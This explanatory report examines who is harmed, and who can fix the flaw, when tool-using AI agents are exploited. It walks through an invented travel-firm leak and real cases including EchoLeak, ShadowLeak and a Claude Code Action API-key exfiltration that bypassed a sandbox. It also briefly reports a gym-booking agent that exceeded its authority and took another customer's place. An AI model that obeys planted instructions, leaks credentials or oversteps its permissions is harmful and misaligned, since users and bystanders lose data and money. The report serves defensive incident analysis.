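# Who is harmed and who must fix it when an AI agent is exploited

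## The parties behind an AI agent and how an exploit passes between them

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that runs it in a loop and lets it read data and take actions through tools. An agent can answer a question about flights, as a chatbot can, but it can also search for the flight, fill in the booking form and email the ticket. Companies use agents to sort support requests, update customer records, write code and work through inboxes. Because an agent can take actions, an outsider who manipulates one can cause damage, often to people who had no part in building or choosing it.

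Such incidents are hard to resolve partly because few agents are made entirely by one company. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) lists models, system prompts, plugins and third-party tool servers among the parts that different suppliers contribute.

### Who supplies what

The *model vendor* trains the language model and usually serves it over the internet. The model on its own only turns text into more text. The *agent maker* writes the software around it, often called a harness, which assembles the text the model receives, keeps a memory of earlier steps and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. A *tool provider* runs a service the agent can call, such as a mail system, calendar or database, or the connector to it. A *cloud host* rents out the computers on which all this runs.

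Writing a separate connection between every agent and every tool would be slow, so many agent makers rely on a shared standard. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the model vendor Anthropic released in November 2024. A *protocol steward* maintains such a standard and its official code libraries. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), uses a travel-planning assistant to show how a request passes through MCP. A person types a request into an app, which passes it to the model. The model produces a structured request, such as one for a flight search. A client library turns that request into an MCP message, an MCP server matches the message to a registered tool, and the tool's results return along the same path. The standard fixes the form of the messages but leaves much of the security to whoever implements it.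 Authorisation is optional, and the NSA found that many implementations have no authentication.

The *deployer* is the company or project that puts the agent into use. It chooses the agent's parts, writes its standing instructions, and gives it data and credentials. The *user* is the person who makes a request of the agent or on whose behalf it acts. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both deployer and user. A *bystander* is a person or organisation harmed by an exploited agent that they did not supply, deploy or use.

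One company can hold several of these roles. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent software for ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which the agent works, but it has limited control over what happens when the agent uses an outside tool. By contrast, HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's customer-relations software, and each business customer fills in the templates that define what its own agent does. Staufer and colleagues describe the deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. Apart from the leading US laboratories and some Chinese developers, the agent makers in the index built on another company's model, mostly GPT, Claude or Gemini. Twenty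 of the 30 agents supported MCP.

Knowledge about the system, like control over it, is divided among the parties, and none of them has all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best what they want the system for, but they may not know about limitations that someone earlier in the chain found.

### How planted text becomes an action

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. It works because the agent software joins the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just fetched into one long text, which the model continues piece by piece. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval. Nothing inside the model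 firmly separates the recruiter's request from the candidate's document, so the model can treat the hidden line as a request too.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in a December 2025 piece that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, an older attack on databases to which web developers often compare it. Both attacks smuggle in commands as data, but developers can stop SQL injection properly because database software can keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix. Vendors train models to give real instructions priority, which lowers the attack's success rate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model.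 Neither piece proves that a full fix is impossible, but a deployer dealing with an incident now should assume that the next model update will reduce the weakness without removing it.

Text does little harm until something acts on it. An agent acts with *credentials*, which are keys, passwords or access tokens that the deployer or user has given to the agent software so that outside services will accept its requests. Each credential carries permissions, such as reading one calendar or sending mail from a company's address. When the model's output contains a request to send a message, the agent software passes the request and the credential to the mail tool. The mail tool confirms that the credential is valid and sends the message, but this check does not detect that the request originated in a stranger's email.

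Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a component that an outsider induces to misuse its legitimate authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the problem to a 1988 paper by Hardy and notes that manipulating a prompt once produced incorrect text but, with tools, now produces incorrect actions.

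In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) suggest tracing two things when an agent calls a tool. The first is how authority passed from the user through the deployer to the agent, and the second is where the text behind the action came from. An inbox is relevant to both, because the agent has permission to read it and strangers can write to it. After a prompt injection, the delegation of authority can look normal even though the text behind the action came from an outsider.

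The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical case in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. Such an incident can go unnoticed because a trusted agent carried out every step, which makes the logs look legitimate.

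How much harm a prompt injection does depends largely on the agent's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, explains that an injection that achieves little in a tightly confined agent with few permissions can leak data or change systems in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. The brief borrows a rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", for the most dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Each of these can look harmless to the company that supplies it, since a mail tool is supposed to send mail and a customer database is supposed to answer queries. The danger arises when someone connects them, usually the deployer, who may know less about prompt injection than any of the suppliers.

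### An invented case: the travel firm

In this invented example, a travel firm uses an agent to handle incoming email. The agent reads each message, looks up the booking in the customer files, and replies or forwards documents to hotels and airlines. An outsider sends a message containing planted instructions. The agent follows them, collects the passport details of 400 people from the files, and sends the details to the outsider through a third-party mail tool.

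Of the 400 people, 340 are customers who book with the firm by email. The other 60 are customers' relatives who never dealt with the firm. Someone else entered their passport numbers for a family booking.

| Role | In the invented case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The first supplier | The model, including how well it resists planted instructions |
| Agent maker | The second supplier | The software that builds the model's input and carries out its requests |
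| Tool provider | The third supplier, a mail service | The sending of messages, and any limits on recipients that the service offers |
| Protocol steward | The body that maintains MCP, which links the agent software to the mail tool | The standard and its official code libraries |
| Cloud host | A company that rents servers to the travel firm | The machines and storage |
| Deployer | The travel firm | The choice of parts, the customer files, the credentials and permissions |
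| Users | The 340 customers, whose emailed requests the agent handles | Their own requests |
| Bystanders | The 60 relatives | Nothing |

Each of the three suppliers could say that its part worked much as described. The model vendor had warned that the model sometimes follows planted text. The agent software carried out a well-formed request, and the mail tool sent a message for a client with a valid credential.

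### Five questions in place of one

Asking who is to blame when an AI agent is exploited combines five questions: who attacked, who was harmed, whose component was weak, who can fix it, and who has a legal duty. The answer to each can be a different party.

The attacker in the travel case is the outsider who planted the text, and investigators may never identify them. Other incidents have no attacker. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The agent booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The customer who lost the place was a bystander harmed without an attack, so an inquiry that looked only for an attacker would not address the harm.

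An exploit can harm anyone whose data the agent can read or whom its actions affect, whether or not they have a contract with any of the parties. The 60 relatives have no account with the travel firm and may not know that it holds their passport numbers, let alone that an agent can read them. They are also the least likely to be on any list of customers to notify.

An exploit rarely results from a weakness in only one part. In the agencies' purchasing case, the attacker got in through a minor tool, but the losses were large because the organisation had given the agent far more access than it needed and had reviewed that access only once, at the start. In the travel case, the weakness could lie in at least three places: the model followed instructions in a stranger's text, the agent software passed on an unusual request without checking it, and the firm let an agent that reads strangers' mail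 send passport data to any address. Finding the cause is even harder when several agents work together, and the agencies warn that scattered logs can obscure which component or design choice caused an error.

The party with the weak part can be different from the party able to fix it. The travel firm cannot retrain the model, but it can restrict outgoing mail to approved recipients, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for this sort of attack. That restriction would have stopped the passport details from leaving by that route. If the mail tool has no such setting, the tool provider may have to add one, even though its product had no defect in the ordinary sense. David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion among developers, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then not open customer files. The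 rule is sound as security, but it would also remove much of what the travel firm bought the agent for, and the deployer has to weigh that loss.

Writers disagree about who should bear the legal duty. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places ultimate responsibility for an agent with its owner, because whoever receives a service can refuse it. Agent software need not act on what the model returns, and nobody forced the owner to use the agent. On this view, the travel firm is responsible for the leak. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes registering which participant controls each layer of a system, so that whoever controls a failed layer can be held liable. Burgess's principle is fair to a firm that could judge what it was accepting, but Staufer and colleagues observe that a deployer typically cannot inspect how the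 underlying model behaves. Liability by layer avoids that problem, but somebody must first establish which layer failed, and in the travel case three did. The EU's AI Act already distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

The first step after an exploit is to establish the harm, because the number of people affected and what they stand to lose determine how urgent everything else is. The second is to find the party that can remove the flaw or close the exploit's route. The duties that contracts and published frameworks assign come third, since the party they name may not be able to act. Only then is it clear where to send the report and whether several vendors must coordinate their fixes and public notice. Legal duties to repair, notify and compensate come last, although some legal deadlines start to run as soon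 as a firm learns of a breach.

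## Establishing who is harmed

A customer list can leave out bystanders, such as the 60 relatives in the travel firm case. A full count of the people harmed therefore requires listing everything the exploit affected, then identifying the people harmed through each item.

### The harm inventory

An investigator begins with the logs of what the agent read, changed and sent, and lists every asset the exploit touched. Assets fall under five headings: data, credentials, money, the integrity of records (whether they are still correct) and availability (whether a service still works). For each asset the investigator then writes down:

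- its owner, meaning whoever is entitled to decide what happens to it;
- the people it concerns, who may never have dealt with the owner;
- the party whose authority the agent used to reach it;
- whoever pays for the loss.

One asset can produce four different names. If a nurse's agent leaks a patient's record, the hospital controls the record, the patient is the person it concerns, the nurse's login opened it, and an insurer may pay. For the travel firm the inventory looks like this:

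| Asset | Owner | People it concerns | Authority used | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: passport details | The firm, which controls the copies | 340 customers and 60 relatives | The firm's, through the agent's access to its files | Travellers who replace a passport or deal with fraud, unless the firm reimburses them |
| Credentials for the files and the mail tool | The firm | Everyone whose data they open | The firm's | The firm, which has to replace them |
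| Money: charges for the model and the mail tool | The firm | The firm | The firm's | The firm, on top of the cost of investigating |
| Integrity: bookings and sent mail | The firm | Customers with bookings | The firm's | The firm, which has to check the records, though it knows of no false entry |
| Availability: replies to email | The firm | Customers waiting for an answer | None, since the firm itself switches the agent off | Customers through delay, the firm through staff time |

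The count is 340 users, 60 bystanders and one deployer, the firm itself. None of the suppliers lost anything on the list. Customers whose emails went unanswered while the agent was off are another group, which may overlap with the 340 users. The firm can count these customers from its inbox.

The outsider in this case used the firm's credentials without holding them. If the agent had also sent out a password or access key, the inventory would have to include everything else it gives access to, because a copy would still work after the firm switched off the agent.

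Integrity and money should have their own rows in an inventory of harms, because an attacker may want to change a record rather than read one. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test by the security company Tenable, which built a travel-booking agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents without writing code, and filled it with invented customers. The testers chose a lookup tool that they expected to return one booking at a time, but the agent ran it several times and returned other customers' card details. The testers also got the agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because its permission to edit a booking extended to the price. With real data, the card details would have put other customers at risk, while the free trip would have cost only the travel company, a loss that an inventory confined to leaked data would have missed.

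Sometimes the deployer has no log to start from. Researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail. A crafted email led the agent to search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request left from the service's own machines, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might hold no trace of it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. The demonstration does not show that anyone attacked real users, but a company facing such an attack would have to ask the vendor for records before it could count the people affected. Until the records arrive, it should count separately the people whose data certainly left and the larger number whose data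 the agent could have read.

### Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems

A vendor that receives many reports of flaws needs a rule for which to handle first. Microsoft publishes one, the *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, in which the rating of a prompt injection depends on whom it affects. The rating is Critical if an attacker can take "another user's data", or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, without that user doing anything. If the user must first do something, such as click a link, the rating is Important. Microsoft's security staff use these ratings as guidelines and also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

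Under Microsoft's severity scheme, the same planted text could be rated Critical in one case and not count as a vulnerability in another. Microsoft's announcement of the scheme, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, put manipulated answers out of scope if only the attacker sees them. It assigned higher severity to answers that other users see or that feed into decisions affecting them. Researchers can still report a case that affects only the attacker, but as ordinary product feedback.

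The reasoning is sound for a chatbot. If a user types strange instructions and gets a strange answer, nobody else is worse off. If Microsoft treated every such answer as a vulnerability, its staff would have less time for reports of actual theft.

The rule suits agents less well, because an action in the attacker's own session can cost somebody else money. In Tenable's free trip example, the deployer lost money when the attacker changed their own booking. An analyst who looked only at the prompt-injection ratings might conclude that nobody was harmed, because the attacker took no other customer's data. Microsoft has some room to deal with such a case, since its older categories, such as tampering with stored data, still apply to AI systems, but whoever applies the scheme has to notice that someone other than a user was harmed.

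Deployers can also be harmed when someone extracts a service's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. Microsoft does not count this as a vulnerability, so if a company's prompt contained confidential discount rules and they leaked, the company would have no severity rating to cite under this scheme. Keeping secrets out of the prompt is better protection.

The scheme is harder to apply to bystanders because it refers throughout to users. In the Australian Signals Directorate's gym case, the person who lost a place on the waiting list was not a user of the agent and had no session for anyone to break into. The travel firm's leak raises a milder version of this problem. The outsider obtained customers' data without any customer clicking anything, which fits the description of a Critical flaw, so a vendor would probably judge the urgency correctly. But the vendor would count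 the relatives under "another user's data" only if somebody remembered that a customer's file can contain other people's passport numbers.

The scheme also has ratings that depend on how sensitive the data is. If an attacker reconstructs what other users typed into a model, Microsoft rates the flaw Important when the text was confidential and Low when it was general or public. The number of users affected still doesn't change the rating, so a flaw that exposes one user's confidential text is rated the same as one that exposes a million users' confidential text.

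In a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, outside researchers describe building an agent with Microsoft's tools and making it leak data without a click. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, its top rating, and issued a fix within two months. The rating therefore reflected what happened to the data, even though Microsoft had not configured the agent.

### Harm inside and outside the vulnerable system

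Many security teams rank flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports incident-response teams, maintains it. In version 4, released in November 2023, an analyst records harm to the *vulnerable system*, which contains the flaw, and to any *subsequent system*, which is another system harmed as a result. For each, the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None.

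According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), if a flaw in a web application affects visitors' browsers, the application is the vulnerable system and the browsers are subsequent systems. The browsers may have no flaw of their own.

With an agent, the difficulty lies in deciding where one system ends and the next begins. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification itself, defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies. A component that serves only one other system counts as part of that system. In the travel firm's case, an analyst could treat the agent and the customer files as a single system or as two, with these results:

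| Rating in CVSS version 4 | Agent and files as one system | Files as a separate system |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | Over the network, low complexity, no special conditions, no privileges, no user interaction | The same |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | None |
| Confidentiality, subsequent system | None | High |
| Integrity and availability, both places | None | None |

The same 400 passport records move from one row to another depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. Staff also use the customer files, which is a reason to treat them as a separate system. But FIRST usually treats a database as part of the web application that shares its credentials, and it finds no subsequent impact where an application already had a valid path to a shared resource. The travel firm had given its agent such a path, which favours treating the agent and the files as a single system,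 though another analyst could reasonably disagree. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the individual ratings with it. For an agent, the ratings are more informative than the score because they show where the analyst drew the boundary.

Under either choice, the CVSS ratings don't account for the 400 people. FIRST excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost from CVSS, so a leak of one passport could receive the same ratings as a leak of 400. Users don't count as part of a subsequent system either. When a flaw crashes a web server, for instance, FIRST treats the effect on the server's users as secondary. Version 4 lets analysts record harm to human safety, but only where they can predict physical injury, which excludes identity theft.

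A deployer can adjust a published score by rating how badly a loss of confidentiality would affect its organisation or the individuals associated with it, such as employees and customers. This is of limited help because the default rating is already the highest, so the adjustment can only lower the score, and the relatives probably do not count as associated with the travel firm.

A low CVSS score for an agent component is weak evidence that few people could be hurt. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test for "skills" (packages of instructions that people add to agents), reports CVSS version 4 scores of only 1.84 for its data-exposure category and 2.30 for its supply-chain category, both in the Low band. Its separate scale for agent risks still rated both categories as suspicious, because the skills' instructions could lead an agent to send data out or load harmful code while running.

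### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that a malicious message can endanger people other than its recipient. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

The attack began with an email that any outsider could send to an employee. Its instructions got past Microsoft's filter because they were worded as if for a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material. The planted instructions then led Copilot to put internal information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, and a trusted Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy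 and Gujral, 2025), Copilot's answer could also omit any mention of the email. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

The inventory for EchoLeak lists a different person at almost every point. The employee received the message, and their permission to read files provided the authority. The exposed material could be anything Copilot had assembled to answer the question. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists the conversation so far, the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats among the possible sources. Most of that material belongs to the employer, and much of it concerns other people, such as a colleague discussed in a personnel file or a client named in a contract. Those people might not use Copilot or know that the employee does.

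Neither the employee nor the employer could have repaired the flaw. To the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour would have prevented the attack. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but Microsoft controlled the filters and the software that displayed the answers, and it fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Customers did not have to do anything. The flaw was made public on 11 June.

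No one is known to have been harmed by EchoLeak, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Many organisations were exposed, however. Reddy and Gujral put the number of businesses using Copilot at more than 10,000 by mid-2024, and Ravia considers it very likely that any organisation using the product was at risk. It would be false to call EchoLeak a breach of 10,000 companies, but just as misleading to treat the flaw as minor because Aim Labs found it before any known attacker did.

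The public entry for EchoLeak, listed under the vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-32711, contains two severity scores. In the copy held by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, Microsoft's score is 9.3 (Critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database's is 7.5 (High). Both use CVSS version 3.1, where analysts record harm beyond the vulnerable system by marking the "scope" as changed. Microsoft marked it as changed and the national database did not. Microsoft also rated the integrity impact Low, while the national database rated it None. Under the version 3.1 formula, the change of scope alone would raise 7.5 to 8.6, and Microsoft's integrity rating accounts for the rest. The scores differ by nearly two points out of ten because analysts described the same leak differently, even though the same documents and people were at risk.

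Severity labels can also differ from scores. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists a different Copilot disclosure flaw that Microsoft labelled Critical, although its CVSS score was 7.5 with scope unchanged. A reader who sees "Critical" in a notice needs to check which rating scheme the label comes from.

Under Microsoft's AI classification, EchoLeak meets the description of a Critical flaw, because an outsider could take a user's data without the user clicking anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that did require a click. A phishing email made Copilot gather sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to follow. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and the current classification would rate it Important. Requiring a click makes an attack less likely to succeed, which is a good reason to deal with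 EchoLeak first, but it doesn't change whose secrets are in the inbox.

### The documentation-site attack

The documents exposed in EchoLeak belonged to an organisation that had chosen Copilot, but an attack that Microsoft Threat Intelligence described in 2026 targeted people with no connection to the agent.

The target was an agent that handled issues, the public requests and bug reports posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It worked on a copy of a major open-source documentation project. Whenever anyone opened an issue, even a stranger with no permission to edit the project, the agent read it and could search the project's files, read them and propose changes. The attacker posted what looked like a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent followed the instructions in it, found a documentation page, added hidden code and submitted the altered page as a proposed change.

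If a maintainer or an automated process had accepted the change, the code would have run in the browser of anyone who opened the page and sent the attacker that visitor's session token, the temporary credential that keeps a person logged in. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test what worked before trying it elsewhere.

The inventory depends on whether the change is accepted:

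| Stage | Asset touched | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes the change | Integrity of a draft | Nobody yet, though a maintainer has to find and reject it |
| The project accepts the change | Integrity of the published site | The project, whose pages now contain hostile code |
| A reader opens the page | The reader's session token | The visitor, and anyone whose data the visitor's account can reach |

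The visitors would have been bystanders, and many would not have known that an agent edited the documentation. CVSS version 4 handles this part of the case fairly well, since the visitors' browsers would be what FIRST calls subsequent systems. But the CVSS score would not reflect how many visitors the site has, which is the figure the project would need most.

The case also suggests that investigators should start counting potential victims at the proposal stage. An investigator who waited for proof of a stolen token would have found no victims at that stage and might have closed the investigation. Investigators could instead use the project's visitor statistics to work out who would be harmed if the next step went ahead.

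### Errors that shorten the list

The easiest mistake is to name only the holder of the account the agent used as the victim. In EchoLeak, that would be the employee who asked Copilot a question, who may have lost less than a colleague whose salary was in the retrieved file. In Tenable's test, the account belonged to the attacker, so naming its holder would have misidentified the attacker as the victim. The inventory should list the account holder as the source of the agent's authority and record who was harmed separately.

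An API key is a code that lets software use a paid service such as a language model. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs an agent inside a project's automated workflows. While investigating attacks on GitHub agents, Microsoft's researchers found that the Action could expose the API key the project used to pay for Claude. They reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the files involved on 5 May.

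When a key issued by Anthropic is stolen, the loss normally falls on the project whose account it identifies. A vendor normally bills the customer for anything done with the key, so the project pays for the thief's usage unless the vendor waives the charge. The project also has to cancel the key and check the bill. Microsoft advises deployers to use a separate key for each workflow and to watch for unfamiliar addresses and sudden increases in use, which would also make it easier to work out how much a thief had spent.

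Microsoft notes that, besides the key, such workflows can hold cloud credentials and the tokens a project uses to publish software packages. An attacker who obtained a publishing token might be able to release a malicious version of a package under the project's name. The inventory would then have to cover everyone who installed that version, including people who had never heard of the agent.

Investigators are most likely to miss bystanders when they search by account. It works better to search the exposed material for people, checking passport fields, names in attachments, and the other parties to email conversations. For the travel firm, this means going through the 400 passport records instead of counting the customers who made the bookings. If the agent took actions, the investigator also has to look for anyone who lost something because of them, as the gym's other customer did.

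The firm may have the relatives' names, passport numbers and dates of birth but no addresses. Whatever the law requires, it would then have to ask the customer who made the booking to pass on a warning or supply contact details. That takes time, and until they are warned, the relatives cannot watch for fraud or replace a passport, so the firm should start on the 60 at least as early as on the 340.

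## Finding the party that can fix the flaw

The people listed in a harm inventory can rarely repair the flaw that harmed them. The travel firm's 340 customers could at most stop emailing the firm, and the 60 relatives had no dealings with it. Only a party that controls part of the system can make the repair. In the travel case, several parties do, and each could say that another is responsible for the repair.

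### Four tests for each party

An investigator can put the same four questions to every party:

1. Would a change here alone have stopped the exploit?
2. Would the change protect every deployment, or only one?
3. What would it cost in money, time and lost function?
4. Does this party have the information and access it needs?

To find out whether one change would have been enough, the investigator replays the incident with only that change and follows the attack to its end. The change is not enough if it only makes the attack less likely to succeed, or if it closes one route but leaves another open. For example, if the travel firm's agent could also open web pages, limiting outgoing mail would not have been enough, because a web address can carry data out, as the image address did in EchoLeak.

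Asking how far a repair reaches distinguishes a fix to the product from a fix to one installation. Lost function should be counted among a repair's drawbacks because it is often the largest one, even though it appears on no invoice. Information and access should be checked separately from skill, because a capable engineer at the model vendor still cannot edit the travel firm's permissions or see which hotels it deals with.

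For the travel firm the answers look like this:

| Party and possible change | Stops this leak alone? | Reach | Cost | Information and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor: train the model to resist planted text | No, it lowers the success rate | Every agent on that model | High, with months of training and testing | Controls the model, but cannot see the firm's files or permissions |
| Agent maker: hold any message containing passport data until a person approves it | Yes, if the check recognises the data | Every customer who installs the update | Some engineering, plus delays for customers who send such data legitimately | Controls the software, but does not know whom the firm trusts |
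| Mail service: let clients restrict recipients | Yes, once the firm fills in the list | Every client that uses the setting | Some engineering | Can block an address, but does not know which ones to block |
| Travel firm: withdraw or limit the permission to send | Yes | The firm only | Little money, some lost function | Knows its recipients and controls the credential |

The cloud host is not in the table because the data left through a mail service that the firm needed to reach. The protocol steward could have done little either, because the request to the mail tool was well formed.

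The firm could make its repair the same day. The agent maker and the mail service would take longer, but their repairs would also protect other companies. An investigator should therefore expect to name one party to contain the damage now and perhaps another to make the lasting change.

### The least-cost avoider

Economists call the party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply the *least-cost avoider*. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making that party pay for the accident gives it a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one.

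Suppose the travel firm could build its own list of approved recipients for $2,000 in staff time, while the mail service would have to spend $100,000 to add such a list to its product. If only the travel firm needs the list, it is the least-cost avoider. But if 500 firms use the mail service in the same way, their separate lists would cost $1 million, and the mail service could fix the flaw for less. The two costs are equal at 50 firms. Someone investigating a single incident probably won't know whether 5 firms or 5,000 use the service this way.

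Even correctly identifying the party that can fix the flaw may not get it fixed. The mail service would pay the $100,000, while most of the benefit would go to its clients and their customers. Clients could offer to pay for the setting, but the 60 relatives, who have a great deal to lose, have no contract through which to offer payment.

The idea also works only if one party's precaution is enough. In the travel case, the mail service might have to build the setting and the firm fill it in, and neither step would protect anyone alone. The party with the cheapest precaution may also not know that it has one. A small travel firm that has never heard of prompt injection will not think to restrict its agent's mail, even if doing so would cost little.

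Cost is therefore best used to rank only the changes that would be enough to fix the flaw and that some party has the access to make.

### Flaws in one part and flaws in the combination

A *component flaw* is one part's failure to do what its maker intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it mistakenly exempted a network-testing command that could also send data out. Anthropic maintained the list of exemptions, so it was clearly responsible for fixing the flaw.

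A *combination flaw* arises when every part works as its maker intended, but connecting the parts makes harm possible. An investigator can distinguish it from a flaw in a single part by asking whether the suspect part would still be unsafe in a different system. The exemption would be a mistake wherever Claude Code ran, but the travel firm's mail tool would be safe in an agent that never read strangers' messages.

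*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports a combination of this kind. The team, from IBM Research, attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025 with the owners' cooperation. One was an assistant that diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub. Its developers ran it on the company's production cloud, which they considered secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Those applications performed fixed functions, but the assistant composed its own commands after reading text that strangers had written. The testers took control of the machine running the assistant, and from there could reach stored copies of other customers' code.

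The assistant also had a component flaw, because its list of permitted commands included some that could start other programs. But correcting the list would have left the weak isolation in place for the next attacker who found a way in.

The assistant's developers had also relied on the person who asked it to look at a bug report. They held that anyone who did so was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." The testers hid instructions in a report so that the model received them but a person reading the page could not see them. The person who approved the work therefore lacked the information to judge it, however carefully they read the page.

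Combination flaws often have no owner because each party, like the travel firm's suppliers, can truthfully report that its part works. Deployer and supplier may each expect the other to add the safeguards, even though the deployer seems the natural owner because it made the connection. In the second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a platform for building agents, the developers imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into service. A user could just as easily have expected the platform to include them.

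Even a component flaw can be left with no one responsible for fixing it if the report is misclassified. *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (Tenable, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. When the agent worked on a proposed change, the Action could, without asking anyone, start tool servers named in the proposer's files. Tenable reported this on 12 February 2026. The next day, a bot at HackerOne, the platform that handles Anthropic's bug reports, classed it as a configuration issue rather than a vulnerability. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day and confirmed a fix on 24 March.

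The bot's label would have made thousands of possible deployers responsible for the problem, though none of them had chosen the setting, which the Action switched on for every project. The dispute about how MCP's official libraries execute commands involves the same disagreement over whether risky behaviour is a flaw in the product or a result of how users configure it.

### The Claude Code GitHub Action

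The flaw that Microsoft reported in the same Action on 29 April 2026 had elements of both kinds. The researchers set up a test project in which anyone could trigger the agent by posting an issue, including people without permission to edit the code. That setting automatically turned on a protection that ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which the software had removed the project's secrets.

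The agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main program, which still held the project's API key. The tool could open a system file that listed the program's settings, including the key. The researchers planted instructions that presented reading this file as a routine compliance task and asked for the key in a slightly altered form. The agent followed them. Depending on the project's settings, an attacker could then have collected the key through a web request, a public comment or a public log.

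| Part, and who controls it | What it did | What it failed to do | Effect of a change here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | Would probably have refused to print a recognisable key | Followed a stranger's instructions and gave out the key in altered form | Fewer successful attacks, with the path still open |
| File-reading tool (Anthropic) | Read the file that the model's output requested | Ran outside the sandbox that protected shell commands | **Closed the path**: from Claude Code version 2.1.128 the tool refuses to open several sensitive system files |
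| Secret scanner (GitHub) | Hides text that matches known credential formats | Found no match, because the key had been altered | Could catch this alteration, but not every other one |
| Repository settings (the project) | Turned on the sandbox for shell commands | Brought strangers' text, a secret key and an outward channel together | Could close the path for that project only |

Anthropic released the new version on 5 May, six days after the report. The company supplies both the model and the agent software, and it made this repair in the software. An investigator who had correctly listed Anthropic as the responsible party, but not which product needed the repair, might have waited for a model update instead.

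The repair does well on the four tests. It stops this route whatever the model does, and it reaches every project that runs the new version. It probably causes users little inconvenience, since an agent that sorts bug reports rarely needs the blocked files. Anthropic also had the source code, which was important for finding this flaw. An hour of automated probing from outside found nothing useful, and Microsoft's researchers discovered the flaw only after they gave an AI model the Action's code and directed its analysis.

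An earlier repair had been less complete. In January the security researcher RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, had reported ways to make the agent read the same system file through shell commands. Anthropic responded by removing secrets from the environment in which those commands ran, but the file-reading tool could still reach the same key. To judge whether a repair is enough, an investigator has to list every route to the asset, including those no attacker has used yet. The repair in May blocks particular files, so it may not be the last. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system.

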